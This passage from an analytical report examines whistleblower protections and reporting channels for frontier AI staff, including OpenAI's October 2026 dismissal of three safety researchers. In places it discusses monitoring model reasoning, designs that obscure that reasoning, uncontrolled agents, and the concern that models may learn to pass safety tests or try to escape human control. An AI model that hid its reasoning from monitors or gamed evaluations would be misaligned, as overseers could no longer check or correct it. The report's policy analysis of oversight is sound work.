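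The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so this should be easier than in California. But she would also need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately. If her manager had promised to restart the approvals next month, the company could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues know of no precedent for this requirement in federal whistleblower law, and expect courts to take years to settle what it means. They also argue that she would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. That may overstate the burden, since the bill protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation, but the company could still dispute whether she met the extra condition.

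Her position would be much stronger if the missing safeguard had been a limit on who could copy the model's files, because she could then report a security vulnerability without having to identify a broken law or a specific danger to the public. It seems odd that her protection depends so heavily on which promise the company broke.

If the company punished an employee for reporting, she could complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

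For many AI employees, even double back pay might not cover the loss. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and wins after a year out of work. She would receive $600,000 in back pay, before interest, but might have lost $2 million in shares she had not yet earned. The bill doesn't mention shares, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unearned ones is unsettled. They would add shares explicitly, along with protection against retaliation that affects immigration status. An engineer on an H-1B visa might have to leave the country within 60 days of losing her job, long before the 180 days end.

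The bill offers no reward for reporting, and it doesn't require whoever receives a report to investigate it or take any other action.

S. 1792 is also still only a bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

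### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets minimum standards that member states put into national law. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

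The definition of a breach is also broad, covering conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful. A person may report reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to hide breaches.

Suppose the engineer works in Dublin. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and she might reasonably suspect that running the model without the promised approvals breaches that duty or defeats its purpose. Lawyers could argue about whether the Act covers a model that the company only uses internally, but she doesn't have to settle that. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope.

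But unlike the two American texts, the Directive has no separate clause for dangers. If no EU rule dealt with the subject of her report, the Directive would not protect her, however serious the risk. Her protection would depend even more on regulation than under S. 1792.

She could report inside the company or go straight to an outside authority. The authority normally has to acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her within three months, or six in justified cases, what it is doing about it. She could also use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office runs it and accepts anonymous reports, in any EU language, from people with a professional connection to these companies. Officials can ask her follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who she is, which helps because her complaint is technical.

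Until recently, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the European Commission's AI Act reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect people who made AI Act reports from retaliation until 2 August 2026. To be protected from retaliation, someone in Europe who had reported OpenAI's uncontrolled agents in June would have had to show that the report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as information security.

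Most frontier AI staff work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract could send the AI Office the same report, but if her employer found out and fired her, she would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights.

| | SB 53 (in force) | S. 1792 (proposed) | EU Directive with the AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work |
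| What they can report if no rule is clearly broken | A danger that could cause a catastrophe | A substantial and specific danger that the company has not dealt with properly, or a security lapse | Conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| Outside recipients | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | National authorities and EU bodies, or the public under stricter conditions |
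| The engineer's best argument | The company broke its published framework | The company ignored a specific danger | The company may have breached its duty to reduce risk |
| Main weakness for her | Her job may fall outside the definition | Any response by the company gives it a defence | The AI Act may not cover purely internal models |

### Trade secrets

The American texts limit the risk to companies' trade secrets by protecting employees only when they report to officials or to certain people inside the company. California also exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

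EU law goes further and can protect an employee who discloses a trade secret, if she has reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal a breach. The engineer could hand over the approval records, since they are the evidence. She would have trouble justifying handing over a copy of the model's design, because it has nothing to do with whether anyone approved the changes.

Public disclosure is harder to reconcile with secrecy. According to a European Parliament summary, the Directive's protection for going public depends partly on whether the person has already used official channels and whether the danger is imminent or manifest. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add similar protection when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Companies can fairly object that an employee may misjudge these conditions, and that nobody can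 take back a published secret. But without such an exception, an official who ignores a report can keep the matter from the public indefinitely, unless the employee gives up her protection.

### Bad faith

An employee might invent a safety concern to damage a rival or avoid dismissal for poor work. Someone who knows a report is false has no reasonable grounds to believe it, so none of the three texts protects it. The National Whistleblower Center, an American group that supports whistleblowers, notes that the Directive protects people who make an honest mistake and disregards motive. An engineer who dislikes her manager can therefore make a protected report, which is sensible if the approval records prove her right.

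Employers can also still dismiss people for other reasons. In California, a company with good records of an employee's poor work could use them to show that it would have dismissed her anyway, though it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard.

Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help honest employees, who rarely have evidence of their managers' motives. It would also make abuse easier, because someone who expected to lose his job next month would have a reason to file a report this week.

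### Vague standards

Employers and employees need to know in advance what the law protects. Luskin argues that the many qualifications in SB 53 will make lawsuits long and expensive, and may discourage people with valid concerns from reporting them. The threshold of 50 casualties is hard to apply because no engineer can calculate whether unapproved code changes might hurt 40 people or 60. A vaguer phrase can be easier to apply if courts have already interpreted it.

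The main defence of "substantial and specific danger", the standard in S. 1792, is that it has precedent. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used it for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But the precedents come from government workplaces and may offer little help with a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands. A company could argue that unapproved changes are only a general worry until someone identifies what the model might do with them.

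Other parts of the bill are vague, and no precedent yet clarifies them. The phrase "appropriately respond" has no settled meaning. The definition of an AI violation includes any breach of federal law "committed during" the development of AI. Read literally, that could cover accounting fraud unrelated to any model.

Legislators could make the engineer's position clearer by writing more specific safety duties. If a law required human approval of every change an AI model makes to a company's training systems, she would only have to check whether anyone had approved the changes, rather than estimate casualties or judge her manager's response.

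## How auditors and inspectors depend on employees

Suppose the engineer who found the unapproved code changes reports them to a regulator. At first the regulator has only her word, but if it can demand documents, it can ask the company for one team's approval records for one month. Those records should confirm or refute most of what she said. Without her report, the regulator would not know which team or month to check. A former employee's complaint similarly gave federal inspectors a reason to look closely at Theranos.

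Records also help a regulator separate correct reports from false ones. In the earlier hypothetical case, staff sent in 135 reports, of which 40 were correct. Suppose the records support nine in ten of the correct reports and, misleadingly, one in ten of the false ones. If the regulator keeps only the supported reports, it has 36 correct ones and about 10 false ones, which raises the correct share from about three in ten to nearly four in five. Anyone who can't see the records has to judge all 135 reports by how convincing they sound.

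Insiders can also reveal that an official answer was incomplete. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI replied to a letter from Representative Greg Casar. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar pointed out that OpenAI's reply had not mentioned these warnings, and sent 11 more sets of questions. Without the insiders, the lawmakers would have had no reason to notice the omission. But a company has no legal duty to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, so they could not demand the records.

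### What employees can compare and explain

A published safety commitment gives employees something definite to compare with what their company does, and outsiders can sometimes make the comparison too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections. It also reported that Anthropic's policy at the time lacked the detailed warning signs for the fourth level that the original promise had included. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

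The journalist needed only public documents, but an employee can do the same for conduct the public never sees, such as whether the company ran a test it had promised. However, a company can rewrite its promises. Anthropic did not explicitly mention removing this one in its main list of changes, though it did show the removal in a marked-up copy of the policy. An employee who relies on last year's wording may find that she is reporting a change of policy rather than a breach.

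Auditors also need staff to explain what documents leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. A graph might show that a model wrote most of a team's code in October, while the team knows that it gave the model only the easy tasks.

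Auditors and inspectors also depend on employees to assess good news. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in late October that its new monitoring tools had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This is encouraging, but the people who built the tools would know how far they had tuned them to that attack and how many false alarms the tools raised.

### The dismissals of October 2026

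On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers with close ties to outside safety organisations. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on the inquiry and had earlier helped to found Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025 the three had worked together on a paper that urged companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people could catch a model planning something harmful.

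By summer 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would make this reasoning harder to read. The Wall Street Journal reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

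Greenblatt was also helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, under contract to METR. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Greenblatt was investigating OpenAI with its permission while trying to influence how AI companies designed their models, so a message to him could be part of an approved inquiry, a contribution to a policy debate or a leak. An outsider could not tell which without reading it.

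On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

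CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports OpenAI's first explanation, that the three fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a further statement from 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust, beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the decision was about raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI did not dismiss anyone for that. They did not reveal what the information was or who had received it, because the company generally keeps such matters private.

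The researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. In an open letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, added that they were not The Information's source and did not know who was. They had no motive, they wrote, because the article undermined their own work on limits that all companies would accept. They gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

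- Korbak says he heard, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
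- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak accepts that he used Signal, and OpenAI says it had not approved the app but that this was not its only reason. He calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution. They may also have erased the best evidence of what he and Greenblatt discussed, making it harder for him to clear himself and for OpenAI to prove a leak. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and OpenAI did not accuse the three researchers of doing so in its 9 October statement.

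OpenAI had some reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Korbak and Balesni believe that they lost their jobs for putting safety first. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished the cause was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. An official allowed to read OpenAI's investigation file in confidence could probably tell which explanation is right.

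### Whether staff will still talk to evaluators

The researchers warned mainly about their former colleagues. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that people at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees would not dare to tell auditors what was really going on.

This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff since. OpenAI replied that its researchers argue about safety every day and that many already work productively with outside organisations. But staff have reason to be afraid even if OpenAI acted fairly. They know that the company dismissed the person whose job was to talk to METR, and that he says he was dismissed for how he did it. They don't know what he did wrong, if anything, so they can't be sure of avoiding it.

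The law may not do much to protect employees who report to private evaluators, because neither California's SB 53 nor the proposed federal whistleblower act lists these evaluators among those who can receive a protected report.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It has not done so, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to thezvi, the assessors can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, but this does not guarantee that those employees will speak freely.

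### Confidential interviews by evaluators

One remedy is for evaluators to interview staff in private, as METR proposed to AI developers in October 2026, according to Reuters. A promise of confidentiality should make people more willing to talk. Staff had no confidential way to give information to the investigators in an inquiry that OpenAI's board commissioned after the attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The inquiry found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and nobody knows whether private interviews would have changed that finding.

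Employees may censor themselves even in private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also considers this problem. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but the staff they interview usually do. Evaluators cannot easily detect self-censorship, because thirty interviews without a complaint might mean that all is well or that everyone is afraid. A year before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, the regulator asked about employees' willingness to raise concerns and heard only positive comments.

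Fear could make an evaluator's interviews much less likely to reveal a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the people interviewed know about a problem, and each has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance of speaking up, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The evaluator would then probably miss the problem, even with the same access and the same questions.

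Publishing what employees say is even harder. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. But under a condition quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

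This rule is reasonable because an evaluator should not publish an office rumour as a finding, but it has the greatest effect where employees are most useful. If a manager gave an instruction that nobody wrote down, Apollo can't verify it from records, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Asking OpenAI for confirmation could also reveal that someone who heard the instruction has talked. Apollo could make this less obvious by routinely asking for confirmation on many subjects, including some that no employee has raised.

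### Regular interviews by regulators

Wasil and co-authors suggested in 2024 that regulators interview AI companies' staff regularly. This has two advantages over waiting for tips. Regular interviews, like routine inspections, make it harder for a manager to tell who has raised a concern. Officials can also ask people at several companies the same question, such as how often they skip a planned test, and see whether the answers change over time.

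Unlike a private evaluator, a regulator with the right powers could interview an employee and then demand records the same day. But those powers also make the interview more formal, which may make employees cautious. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to a federal official can be a crime. An engineer with a vague suspicion might therefore say only what she can prove, even though the suspicion would be the most useful thing she could share. The company may also send a lawyer to the interview or coach its staff beforehand.

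The interviewers would also have to understand the answers. A researcher might mention that a model's written reasoning had become shorter since spring. An interviewer who did not know why this matters would move on to the next question without asking what had changed in training.

### Internal audit

A company can also set up an internal audit team, whose members are employees but report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Such a team could examine the secret model designs that companies refuse to show METR, with less risk of a leak to rivals. It would be there all year and could check a colleague's concern against the records without outside help. It might also have been able to check whether OpenAI treated the three researchers like other staff who used Signal.

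Internal auditors still depend on the company for their pay and careers. The board can reduce this pressure by reserving the power to hire and dismiss the head of the team, but that power doesn't ensure that the team is thorough. At Davis-Besse, internal auditors praised a cleaning they had not checked. If auditors do find a problem, the public and the regulator will hear of it only if the board decides to tell them or the law requires it.

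The researchers addressed their letter to bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee, evidently because they thought these bodies could still act. With an internal audit team, directors could check the claims in such a letter without relying on the managers it criticises.

### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. An employee could therefore be fired for conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier.

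Anthropic already lets staff tell METR's embedded team whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in the few categories closed to METR, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An employee who wants to talk therefore has to remember only a few exceptions. If staff could discuss only approved subjects, she would need permission for each one, and her manager would learn from the request what she planned to discuss.

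The exception for architecture is the weak point, because the researchers' dispute with OpenAI was partly about architecture. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, the engineer who built it may know more about the danger than anyone else, but the exception could restrict what she says about it. A company could let her tell evaluators how the design affects monitoring without explaining how it works, but the two will not always be easy to separate.

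Clear rules also give a company grounds to punish people who break them. A fair policy would name the approved messaging apps, say who decides doubtful cases and explain what happens after an honest mistake. OpenAI's leaders have promised to be forgiving of good-faith mistakes. If they put that in the policy, staff could hold them to it.

### How the channels can weaken one another

An audit can make employees less likely to be believed. A manager who hears a worrying report may answer that outside experts have already checked the model, even if they tested something else. Cotra, who helped write the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape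 human control, and a good score on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. An engineer who doubts a test may keep quiet if a respected evaluator has accepted the result.

Redactions make false reassurance harder to correct. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silence. But if METR has misread the evidence, few people besides Anthropic's staff could notice, and those employees may not be free to explain the mistake in public.

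Leaks can also lead a company to restrict evaluators. Anthropic does not share its architectures with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. Attackers have targeted evaluators, and METR (2026) disclosed that in May they tried and failed to reach its internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. A leak to a journalist may therefore inform the public about one design but lead the company to tell evaluators less about the next. Publicity can also increase evaluators' access, since Altman promised them more only after a summer of embarrassing disclosures about OpenAI's agents.

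Evaluators limit what their staff can say so that companies keep trusting them. METR (2026) tells its employees not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They may discuss specific points, but should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. These rules protect METR's access to companies, which its later evaluations depend on. They also mean that what an AI company's employee tells an evaluator in confidence may go no further.

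An engineer who tells an embedded evaluator about a serious danger may feel she has reported it and see no need to contact a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verification organisations to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the government, but an evaluator without a similar duty might be unable to publish her warning and could not order the company to act on it.
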